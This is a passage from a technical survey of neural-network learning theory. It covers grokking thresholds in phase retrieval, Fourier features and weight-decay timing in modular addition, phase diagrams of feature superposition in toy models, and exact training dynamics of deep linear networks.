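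The experiments used 1,000 to 4,000 input dimensions, with 60 runs for each setting and at most 1,000 steps per run. The share of successful runs jumped from near zero to near one at ratios of about 6 and 3.6, matching the calculated values. The calculation used no constants from trained networks, so it predicts in advance whether the feature forms.

The theory also explains why the delay grows near the threshold. The neuron's overlap with w* starts at about 1/√d, as in the teacher-student plateau, and grows exponentially once the negative eigenvalue has separated from the band. With d = 5,000, the overlap has to grow 35-fold to reach 0.5. This takes about 36 steps at a growth rate of 0.1 per step, and about 360 steps at a rate of 0.01. The useful growth rate depends on the gap between the isolated eigenvalue and the band, and this gap shrinks to zero at the threshold.

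In runs with d = 5,000, the neuron learned nothing at a ratio of 5. The feature appeared after about 300 steps at a ratio of 10 and after about 100 at 15. At 50 it appeared so quickly that the test loss hardly lagged behind the training loss. Grokking is visible only at intermediate ratios, because with less data the feature never forms and with much more the neuron barely overfits. These times follow the predicted trend, but Montanari and Wang do not calculate the step at which the feature appears.

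Unlike Power's transformers, this neuron cannot fully fit its training data. It cannot memorise them with 17.5 examples per weight, and a single GeLU neuron cannot reproduce a square. In one such run, the training and test losses both settled at about 0.6, even though the neuron had found the right direction. The training data are only partly fitted when the feature appears, so "grokking" here means that a gap between the two losses opens and later closes.

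### Where the proof stops

The theorems describe the Hessian after a fixed number of steps, as n and d go to infinity. For the late-time threshold of 6.0, they also assume that the mean-field dynamics settle down. But a neuron that starts with an overlap of 1/√d needs a number of steps proportional to log d to escape. This number also goes to infinity, so the theorems don't cover the escape. Montanari and Wang link the escape to the spectral threshold with a heuristic argument and simulations, and they list a proof as an open problem.

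In networks of moderate size, the two stages of training overlap. Because the critical ratio is lower in the first steps, a real network may learn the feature with somewhat less data than the late-time threshold implies. The transition also depends on the number of neurons, and the theory covers only single neurons and very wide networks. With five GeLU neurons, the simulated transition was at about 3.5 instead of 6.

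Physicists had already proposed a similar explanation. Stefano Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2020) used statistical mechanics to trace success in phase retrieval to a change in the Hessian's spectrum. Montanari and Wang consider this explanation correct but point out that the calculation is not rigorous and in general not exact.

### Is 0.5 really the limit?

The threshold of 6.0 is twelve times that of the best known method, which finds a direction correlated with w* at any ratio above 0.5. Marco Mondelli and Andrea Montanari published that method in 2019. It builds a matrix of the same form as the Hessian but uses the best possible g for each label. Gradient descent in effect runs the same kind of method, but the activation function and the loss determine its g. When the neuron started from the output of Mondelli and Montanari's method instead of random weights, it needed about a fifth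 as much data.

For general targets, researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the direction below this algorithmic threshold. A common argument for such conjectures is that no low-degree polynomial in the data can detect the signal. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, constructed random graphs for which this argument fails. Every small set of edges looks like pure noise, so low-degree polynomials detect nothing, yet a test based on the rank of a matrix finds the structure in time proportional to the size of the input. The test still works when a small fixed fraction of the edges is random. Mao's examples depend on special algebraic codes and do not refute the conjecture about hidden directions, but they show that a low-degree argument alone cannot establish it.

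For phase retrieval, the limit holds without the conjecture because the information-theoretic threshold is also 0.5. Below that ratio, no algorithm succeeds, however long it runs. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) describes an algebraic method that recovers w* almost exactly from d + 1 examples if the labels are nearly noiseless. That is a ratio just above 1, which is consistent with the limit. The twelvefold gap is therefore a real inefficiency of training this neuron by gradient descent.

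For other targets, the two thresholds can differ. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) considers symmetric targets with very noisy labels. The ratio needed in principle then grows in inverse proportion to the signal-to-noise ratio, but the ratio at which the best message-passing algorithm succeeds depends on the shape of the target and can be much larger. *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models* (Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo, 2026) proves that a spectral method can match message passing when there are several hidden directions, which was unclear until recently. It leaves open whether some other fast algorithm could do better.

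### Adding numbers on a clock

In modular addition, the network receives two integers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Unlike in phase retrieval, where the researcher chooses the hidden direction, no one chooses a feature in advance, but the task has enough structure for theorists to work out what a good feature looks like.

A 12-hour clock, on which 3 + 10 = 1, shows how sines and cosines solve this. Place each number at an angle of 30 degrees times its value. Then 3 lies at A = 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1, and 10 lies at B = 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The addition formulas give

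cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × 0.5 − 1 × (−0.87) = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.87) = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1. The network can then give each candidate answer c, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.

With this frequency alone, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, which score 0.87. Adding a second frequency, 5, helps because it multiplies every angle by 5, which places neighbouring numbers far apart on the clock.

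| Distance of c from the correct answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The features in this solution, called Fourier features, are the cosine and sine of 2πka/p for a few frequencies k.

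### The circuit inside a transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer they had trained on 30% of all pairs modulo 113. The trained network used five of the 56 possible frequencies. It still worked well when they removed all the other frequencies from its output, but failed when they removed these five.

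They then turned the two ablations into measures they could track during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed. For about 1,400 steps, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, because the network was memorising. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary test loss stayed high. In this period the network increasingly relied on the Fourier features, even for examples it had already memorised. The test loss dropped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, after weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

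The feature thus formed over thousands of steps, and the sudden improvement came from removing something else. A theory that predicts the jump in test accuracy may therefore not predict when the feature forms. Researchers can calculate the measures for earlier steps only after training, because they first have to identify the five key frequencies in the finished network.

### Why training finds sines and cosines

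Andrey Gromov (2023) wrote down explicit weights for a two-layer network that solves the task. Each hidden unit adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b and squares the sum. With angular frequency ω = 2πk/p and phases α and β, the unit computes

(cos(ωa + α) + cos(ωb + β))²

Expanding the square produces the product 2 cos(ωa + α) cos(ωb + β), which contains the term cos(ω(a + b) + α + β). If the output weight for candidate c is cos(ωc + α + β), the unit contributes to the clock's score, cos(ω(a + b − c)). The other terms depend on the phases and cancel in the sum over many units with different phases. Gromov also found weights of this form in trained networks.

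An explicit solution gives the form of the features, but many other sets of weights also fit the training data. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects to the earlier work on these grounds, since gradient descent need not find Fourier features just because they can represent modular addition. Depen Morwani and colleagues (2024) had partly answered this objection using the margin, which is how far the correct answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score for weights of a fixed total size. Under suitable conditions, long training with very weak weight decay maximizes this margin. Morwani and colleagues proved that in a two-layer network with squared activations and enough hidden units, the largest margin requires every unit to use a single frequency and every frequency to appear in some unit.

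The clock scores suggest why all frequencies take part. For an odd prime p, adding the scores of all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −1/2 for each wrong one, so every wrong answer trails by the same margin. Nanda's transformer kept only five frequencies, so the theorem matches the form of its features but not their number. This mismatch does not contradict the theorem, which covers a different architecture and measures the size of the weights in a particular way. The theorem also describes only the end of training.

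In *Li_2*, Tian (2026) divides training into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training labels using the hidden layer's random features, as in lazy training. The error signal it sends back still contains information about the labels. In the second stage, each hidden unit learns from this signal independently, and its weights climb an energy function whose local maxima are the features that emerge. In the third, the units begin to interact, and the error signal shifts towards features that are still missing. For arithmetic tasks of this kind, Tian analyses how the maxima change with the number of training examples and whether the resulting features generalise.

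These derivations depend on knowing that the task has a symmetry suited to sines and cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects to analyses that decompose the weights into frequencies from the start, because they assume that frequencies are the relevant description. It starts instead from statistics of the training data and uses them to explain how a few frequencies come to dominate in a two-layer network trained on partly corrupted labels.

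### Which frequencies win

*Alternating Gradient Flows*, by Daniel Kunin and colleagues, predicts the order in which frequencies appear. The theory applies to two-layer networks that start from very small weights. Most hidden units are dormant at first, meaning their weights turn towards a useful direction but stay tiny. When a unit has aligned well enough, its weights grow quickly and the loss drops. The active units then adjust to one another, while the dormant ones turn towards the remaining error. For modular addition with squared activations, the theory predicts that the network learns frequencies in decreasing order of their strength in the encoding of the input numbers. It also predicts the time and size of each drop in the loss.

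A theorist can calculate this order before the run only if the input code favours some frequencies. The usual one-hot code, which gives each number its own input, contains all frequencies equally, so the starting weights determine which frequency dominates. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses this case, assuming that the frequencies within a hidden unit evolve independently and start out equally strong. The frequency whose starting phases are closest to the relation that the clock solution requires then stays ahead throughout training and comes to dominate the unit.

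This resembles specialisation, where the starting overlaps determine which student unit matches which teacher unit. The data and the task determine the form of the features, but which of the equivalent features the network learns depends on random details of the initial weights. A researcher who knows only the architecture and the training data could predict that a network will use Fourier features, but not which five of the 56 frequencies it will use.

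### Weight decay as a clock

Several studies from 2026 predict the time of onset from the size of the weights. Let V be the sum of the squared weights, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Once the network has fitted its training data, the gradient is small and weight decay dominates, so V shrinks roughly as e^(−2ηλt). If the network generalises when V has fallen from V_mem to V_post, the delay is

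ln(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ)

With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and a tenfold fall in V, the predicted delay is about 1,150 steps, and halving the weight decay doubles it.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests this idea in 293 runs. In 258 runs on modular addition, the delay was approximately proportional to 1/λ over a middle range of weight decay, and the onset time was approximately proportional to 1/η. On sparse parity, V ended higher than at memorisation, and none of the 15 runs showed a delay. The onset time multiplied by ηλ averaged 9.58, which would put the onset at about step 9,600 with the settings Nanda and colleagues used. Their network's test loss began to fall at about step 9,400. The networks differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the order of magnitude is right.

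The law relies on a fitted value, V_post, which is known only from runs that have already generalised. It also needs a constant that depends on the optimiser. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) measured how V shrinks in small transformers trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. V decayed almost exponentially, but at only 0.24 times the rate in the simple formula, so 1,150 steps would become about 4,800.

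*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives the timescale exactly for linear models. In these models, the weights can move in some directions without changing any prediction on the training data. Only weight decay acts along these directions, and the test error falls only as fast as the weights shrink along them. With momentum β, the number of steps is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). Kim also found this scaling in modular addition, where the derivation holds only approximately.

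*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tests whether the size of the weights causes the delay by controlling their norm, the square root of V. Without this intervention, networks generalised when the norm reached a value that varied by only 1–2% across training fractions. Holding the norm above that value delayed generalisation but did not prevent it. The delay grew as about the 7.5th power of the norm, so holding the norm 10% above it roughly doubled the delay. The exponent is a fit to four moduli and has not been derived from theory.

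None of these laws identifies a feature, since weight size carries no information about frequencies. They also cannot cover every case of grokking. Gromov observed it in modular arithmetic with plain gradient descent and no regularisation, and Montanari and Wang's neuron has no weight decay either, so a delay proportional to 1/λ would be infinite in both cases. The same pair of curves can evidently come from a slow decay of memorised weights or from a slow escape along a direction of negative curvature, so we can't tell from the curves alone which theory to apply.

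The theories of modular addition therefore cover different parts of the forecast:

| Theory | Form of the features | Which frequencies | Time of onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov | Explicit weights | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Morwani and colleagues | Proved for the largest margin | All of them | Not predicted |
| Tian | Maxima of an energy function | Missing ones are learned later | Stages and scaling laws |
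| Kunin and colleagues | Derived for small starting weights | Order, from the input code | Times of the drops in loss |
| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | Analysed frequency by frequency | Winner in each unit, from its starting phases | Not its main result |
| Weight-decay laws | Not predicted | Not predicted | Yes, after calibration |

Nanda and Tom Lieberum described the Fourier features publicly in August 2022, before any of these theories appeared, so none of the theories predicted the form of the features in advance. However, a theorist can calculate the order of frequencies and the winner within each unit before a new run starts.

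### A jump in the amount of data

Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel (2024) treat grokking as a first-order, or discontinuous, phase transition. They study networks after training has settled, using a cubic polynomial and modular addition as targets. With little data, the sums that the hidden units compute are Gaussian and centred on zero. Past a critical amount of data, a second state becomes favourable, in which some units overlap strongly with a feature of the target. Just after the transition, units of both kinds coexist, as steam and water do at the boiling point.

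The theory gives the form of the features and the amount of data at which they appear, but not the training step. The link to grokking is an analogy between a sudden change as the dataset grows and a sudden change as training continues. The theory came after the first reports of both grokking and the Fourier features.

Such calculations require solving complicated equations for each architecture. In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) replace them with pen-and-paper estimates of how the required amount of data scales. They estimate the probability that a network with random weights matches the target. If each training example supplies a roughly constant amount of evidence, the number of examples needed is proportional to an energy, the negative logarithm of this probability. For a probability of e^(−1000), the network needs on the order of a thousand examples.

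To estimate the energy, they compare a short list of patterns that a layer could adopt. The layer can stay lazy, amplify one direction in all its units, or have a few units specialise. The pattern with the lowest energy is the predicted one. Take a three-layer network with d inputs and with N_1 and N_2 units in its hidden layers, and let the target be a cubic polynomial of one hidden direction. If both layers stay lazy, the energy scales as d³. If M units in the second layer specialise on the hidden direction, it scales as

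M d + N_2/M

The first term is the energy required for M units to specialise, and the second is the energy required to build the output from only those M units. The sum is smallest at M = √(N_2/d), where it scales as √(N_2 d). In a third pattern, some first-layer units specialise on the direction and every second-layer unit carries a weak copy of the cubic target. The energy of this pattern scales as (N_1 N_2 d)^(1/3).

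With d = 100 and N_2 = 400, the penalty is 1,000,000 for the lazy pattern and 200 for specialisation in the second layer. For the third pattern, it is about 160 if N_1 is 100 and about 250 if N_1 is 400. Widening the first layer should therefore move the specialised units from the first layer to the second. Rubin and colleagues observed this switch in trained networks. Before the switch, the number of specialised first-layer units grew with N_1, as predicted. For networks whose widths grow in proportion to d, the required number of examples was also proportional to d. The method extends to an attention layer, the component of a transformer that compares positions in a text. For one cubic target, it correctly predicted that the number of examples grows as the square root of the text length.

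The estimates ignore all constant factors, so the switch predicted at √(N_2 d), or 200 units in the example, could occur at 100 or 600 in practice. Rubin and colleagues can predict only the patterns on their list, and they do not yet treat several interacting features. They study networks that have reached equilibrium, so their calculation does not include training time. The energy is a lower bound on the number of examples, and it can become uninformative when a network overfits its training set. Grokking begins with such overfitting, so these arguments are better suited to predicting which features a network will eventually have than how long it will first memorise its training data.

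## Networks that store more features than they have dimensions

The networks in the previous sections had enough hidden units for every feature the theory predicted they would learn, but language models probably do not. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (the words and word pieces it reads and writes) in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, and may also represent many abstract concepts. The directions of so many features must overlap. Theories of superposition are meant to predict which features such a network keeps and how it arranges them.

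### A network that rebuilds its input

The standard model comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero most of the time. With probability p the feature is active, and its value is then a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

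h = Wx = x_1 W_1 + … + x_n W_n

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column W_i is the direction of feature i, and b is a list of adjustable biases. Training minimises the average of

I_1(x_1 − x′_1)² + … + I_n(x_n − x′_n)²

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i counts. The features are the entries of the input, so they are known in advance, as in the teacher-student setup. Three things can happen to each one. If W_i is close to zero, the network ignores the feature. If W_i has a length of about 1 and is at right angles to all other directions, the feature has a dedicated dimension. If W_i overlaps with other directions, the feature is in superposition.

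Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, no matter how rarely the features are active. With the ReLU, the result depends on p. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept two of them. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

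### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, n = 2 and m = 1, so W has two numbers. With W = (1, 0), the network stores x_1 perfectly and drops x_2. With W = (1, −1), it stores the difference h = x_1 − x_2, and its outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x_1 = 0.8 and x_2 = 0, then h = 0.8, and both outputs are correct because the ReLU leaves the first at 0.8 and changes the second from −0.8 to 0. If x_1 = 0.8 and x_2 = 0.5, then h = 0.3, and the outputs 0.3 and 0 are both wrong by 0.5.

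The opposite pair therefore makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each error equals the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, with probability p. The bias can reduce this error a little by setting the output to the feature's average value. If both features have importance 1, the losses are:

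| Arrangement | Average loss | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature, W = (1, 0) | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.031 |
| Opposite pair, W = (1, −1) | p²/3 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.003 |

The pair is better when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. If the second feature has a smaller importance I, the boundary becomes p = 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.16 for I = 0.1. Interference adds little loss when features are sparse because that loss falls with the square of p, while the loss from dropping a feature falls only in proportion to p.

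Elhage and colleagues drew a phase diagram for a network with two features and one dimension, with sparsity on one axis and the second feature's relative importance on the other. The second feature is ignored when it is common and unimportant, is stored alone when it is common and important, and shares the dimension with the first when both are rare. At the boundaries, the loss curves of two arrangements cross, so the best weights change abruptly in a first-order transition. Trained networks showed the same three regions.

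The calculated boundaries are sharper than the real ones because the calculation compares only a few fixed arrangements. Tom McGrath solved the case without biases exactly and found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly from one arrangement to another. He also found a fourth arrangement, which occurs when both features are common and important. Both weights are then about 0.71, so the network stores roughly the sum of the two features and cannot separate them.

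The opposite pair also shows a limit of linear probes. Shi and colleagues note that as the two features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all of their variance, but no linear decoder recovers more than half. Both features would therefore appear poorly represented under a linear probe, even though the network reconstructs them almost perfectly.

### Polygons and fractions of a dimension

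In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so each feature slightly activates its neighbours' outputs. A negative bias removes most of this interference. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates the optimal pentagon for inputs with exactly one active feature. Its vectors have length 1.17 and its biases are −0.28. A feature with value 0.5 then produces 0.40 at its own output and nothing at its neighbours. A feature with value 1 produces 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each neighbour. This combination of length and bias weakens interference but introduces small errors in the feature's own output.

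To describe larger networks, Elhage and colleagues defined the share of a dimension that feature i receives:

D_i = |W_i|⁴ / ((W_i·W_1)² + … + (W_i·W_n)²)

A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of a pentagon has 2/5. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values of D clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedrons, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms. The 30-dimensional space had split into small subspaces at right angles, each containing one of these shapes. During training, features jumped between such fractions, and the loss dropped when they did.

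Differences in how often features occur, and correlations between them, distort these shapes. When one of five features became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, and the network dropped the rare feature. The network placed features that tended to be active together at right angles where there was room. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where they interfere least. If two features always occurred together and dimensions were scarce, the network stored only their sum, in a single direction. Predicting the arrangement therefore requires knowing which features occur together as well as how often each one occurs.

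The diagrams show the best arrangement, which a single training run may not find. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent does not easily move from one shape to another. To get the clearest results in two dimensions, they therefore trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

### Why training and Bayesian theory give different orders

Chen and colleagues studied this gap between best and actual arrangements with six features and two dimensions. They used singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same output. The theory measures a solution's complexity by its local learning coefficient, λ. Around each solution is a region of weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ.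 A solution with a small λ sits in a wide, flat region and needs less precision to specify.

For the simplest solutions, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The network has 18 parameters: two weights and a bias for each feature. Rotating all six weight vectors together doesn't change the loss, so at a hexagon the loss rises in 17 directions and λ = 8.5. In a pentagon, the sixth feature's three parameters can also vary within limits without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7. In a variant called the 5⁺-gon, the sixth output is always 1/12, the feature's average value. This requires exact values for those three parameters, so λ is 8.5 again.

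The Bayesian posterior for N training examples concentrates on the arrangement with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

N L + λ log N + c

where L is the loss and c depends mainly on the prior. The first term grows faster than the second, so more data shifts the balance from simple arrangements to accurate ones. The values that Chen and colleagues derived give these free energies:

| Arrangement | L | λ | c | N = 300 | N = 1,000 | N = 2,000 |
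|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.62 | 64.2 | 120.7 | 194.3 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 3.63 | 70.7 | 124.1 | 191.8 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.38 | 69.3 | 113.3 | 167.4 |

The formula predicts that the hexagon overtakes the pentagon at N = 601 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at different values of N, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. None of the formula's constants came from a trained network, so it predicts in advance which features the network represents. The formula is exact only for large N, and the comparison becomes unreliable below about 400 examples.

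Gradient descent behaved differently from the posterior. With 1,000 training examples, runs that started near a four-feature arrangement stayed on plateaus at known arrangements and dropped suddenly from one to the next. One observed sequence went from a square to a pentagon to a 5⁺-gon. No run went from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the posterior favours the hexagon at this amount of data. According to the table, the posterior never favours the 5⁺-gon over both the pentagon and the hexagon. The 5⁺-gon overtakes the pentagon only at about 1,600 examples, when the hexagon has long been ahead of both.

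The two orders can differ because the posterior compares whole regions of weight space, however far apart they are, as the amount of data grows, while gradient descent follows the local slope with the amount of data fixed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the pentagon and the hexagon may be too far apart or separated by a high barrier, or that the transition between them is just rare. The flatness that gives the pentagon its low λ also contributes, because small changes to the sixth feature's weights leave the loss unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow towards the hexagon.

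Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if training moves from one arrangement to another, there is also some amount of data at which the posterior switches from favoring the first to favoring the second. In every transition they observed, the loss fell and the estimated λ rose, as the hypothesis requires. For two transitions between very simple arrangements, the calculation was inconclusive. The hypothesis restricts which transitions can occur in training, but it does not predict which of the permitted ones a run will make or when. Researchers have since estimated λ in transformers, where nobody has a list of possible arrangements.

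### From partial to full representation

Listing polygons is no longer practical with thousands of features. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of appreciable length and the other with directions of almost zero length. Because the features are equivalent, random details of the run must determine which ones the network keeps, as with the frequencies in modular addition. As the width m increased, the network represented more features, until it represented all of them at a critical width.

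The order parameter is r/n, where r is the effective number of represented features:

r = (|W_1|² + … + |W_n|²)² / (|W_1|⁴ + … + |W_n|⁴)

If four directions have length 1 and all others have length 0, r is 16/4 = 4. The fraction r/n rises continuously to 1, unlike the jumps between polygons. Even in the narrow networks, r was larger than m, so both phases involve superposition.

Guo and colleagues estimate the critical width by comparing the costs of leaving a feature out and of representing it. Let E be the average number of active features. The cost of leaving one out is proportional to E/n and does not depend on m. The cost of representing it comes from crosstalk, the small contributions of other active features. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so crosstalk becomes weaker as the network gets wider. After the bias has filtered out most of it,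 the remaining cost is proportional to E² log(n/E)/(nm). The two costs are comparable when m is of the order of

E log(n/E)

For 10,000 features with 50 active, this expression is about 265. Doubling the number of active features raises it to about 460, while increasing the total number tenfold raises it only to about 380. So the critical width depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist. The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

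This is an approximate calculation, not a theorem. Guo and colleagues first saw the two groups in trained networks and then assumed them in the theory. They also gave all represented features the same length and bias and treated crosstalk as Gaussian noise. They then calculated the boundary numerically without fitting any constants, and it agreed with trained networks over a range of values of E. The theory therefore came close to predicting the partial phase's boundary in advance, but the phase's existence was observed rather than predicted.

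The theory is weaker when some features are more frequent than others. In trained networks, frequent features were more likely to be represented. Uneven frequencies also increased the width needed to represent every feature and lowered the loss. The approximation reproduced the increase in width, but for large systems it predicted no change in the loss. Guo and colleagues explained the lower loss with a second calculation, in which frequent features occupy more of the space and receive less crosstalk. That calculation is accurate only when frequencies are slightly uneven, and word frequencies in natural language are very uneven.

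### Optimisers, experts and unfinished training

Where the boundaries lie also depends on weight decay and the activation function. Liu and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the weight decay. With strong weight decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions. When they reversed the weight decay so that it pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented nearly all the features. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that replicated Elhage and colleagues' work, found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions.

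The transitions also depend on architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each input to a few of many small subnetworks. Elhage and colleagues expected such models to use less superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in toy models with two or three features. With a single expert, they reproduced the sharp boundaries. With more experts, the sharp changes gave way to more gradual transitions, although some experts showed an irregular mixture of outcomes between sparsities of about 0.48 and 0.7. In larger toy models with the same total number of parameters, using more experts reduced the number of features per dimension towards one.

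Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the ratio of active to total experts describes mixture-of-experts models better than feature sparsity or importance does. This is probably because the router determines which inputs each expert receives. A feature that is rare in the data can be common among one expert's inputs, and nobody knows how common until the router has been trained. Many current language models are mixtures of experts, so a phase diagram drawn for a single dense network may not apply to them.

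Unfinished training can look like superposition. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (July 2026) repeated the experiments and included a control with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where every feature should get its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, however, about 8% of features appeared to be in superposition at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82% at 0.99. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. Rare features appear in few training examples, so their directions take longer to settle. The same problem could affect rare features in a real network at any checkpoint.

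Bal also reports a regime outside the usual three categories. With 160 features in 20 dimensions and a sparsity of 0.99, every feature had a long direction but a dimension share of only about 0.08. This is probably the full-representation phase. Bal's formula for the share has |W_i|² in the numerator, where Elhage and colleagues have |W_i|⁴. Multiplying Bal's share by the measured |W_i|² of 1.40 corrects for this and gives 0.11, close to the equal share of 20/160 = 0.125. The theory of Guo and colleagues also predicts full representation in this case. On average, E = 1.6 of the n = 160 features are active, so E log(n/E) is about 7, well below the 20 available dimensions. The difference in formula also affects Bal's results for common features. At zero sparsity, Bal classifies all 160 features as dedicated, which is impossible in 20 dimensions.

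### Reading the diagram for a real network

To place a language model's feature on the phase diagram, a researcher would need to know how often it is active, how much it reduces the loss, and which other features compete with it. Elhage and colleagues list estimating these quantities as an open problem. Corpus counts give a rough frequency before training for a concept that someone can name, such as French text. There is no comparable way to estimate importance, and no one has a list of the competing features.

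Guo and colleagues suggest working backwards, using measured losses to infer the statistics of natural language. The dependence of loss on width is of limited use for this. Liu and colleagues found that the rate at which loss falls with width m depends on the feature frequencies when superposition is weak. Under strong superposition, the loss is proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequencies. Four families of open language models showed strong superposition and a loss close to this 1/m law. This agreement supports the toy model, but because the same law holds for so many frequency distributions, we can't use it to infer which one applies to a language model. The absolute size of the loss provides some further information, but this single number depends on the number of active features, the total number of features and how uneven their frequencies are.

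The diagram still supports some comparisons for a dense network. If two features are equally important, the rarer one is more likely to share its dimensions or to be missing, and widening the network should add features roughly in order of frequency. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens is very unlikely to get a dimension of its own. Whether the network represents it at all depends on how close the width is to the critical value. Calculating that value requires knowing how many features are active at once.

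That second question is also hard to answer by measurement. Sparse autoencoders, whose reliability is in doubt, can find only features present in the activations, so they cannot list the ones a network has ignored. A probe for a named concept can test directly for a missing feature. But a linear probe could score poorly either because the feature is absent or because it belongs to an opposite pair and the probe cannot separate it from its partner.

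## Concept directions in linear networks and in large models

A linear probe works only if the concept has a direction, and the probe carries over to new inputs only if that direction stays the same. The toy models of superposition meet both conditions by construction, because each feature is one entry of the input and has one fixed column of weights. In most networks, the directions have to form during training. Theorists can calculate how they form in networks without an activation function, and the same calculation shows when a concept keeps its direction across contexts.

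### Why a linear network can be solved exactly

A deep linear network has two or more layers of weights but no activation function. With two layers, its output is W_2W_1x, which a single matrix could also compute. Training is still nonlinear, because the update to each layer depends on the weights of the other.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for inputs that are uncorrelated and equally strong. The data then affect learning only through the input-output correlation matrix Σ, which records how strongly each input goes with each output. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes:

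Σ = s_1 u_1v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2v_2ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern v across the inputs to a pattern u across the outputs, and the singular value s measures the strength of the link. Let p be the weight with which the first layer passes a mode to the hidden units, and q the weight with which the second layer passes it on to the outputs. If different modes use orthogonal directions in the hidden layer, they do not affect one another, and each obeys

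τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where t counts passes through the data and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The product a = pq is the mode's current strength in the network. If p and q start out equal, the two equations reduce to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. Growth stops as a approaches s, so the curve is S-shaped. It reaches half its final height at

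t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a_0 − 1)

where a_0 is the starting strength. Strong modes therefore come first. Doubling s roughly halves the time, while the starting strength matters only through its logarithm.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

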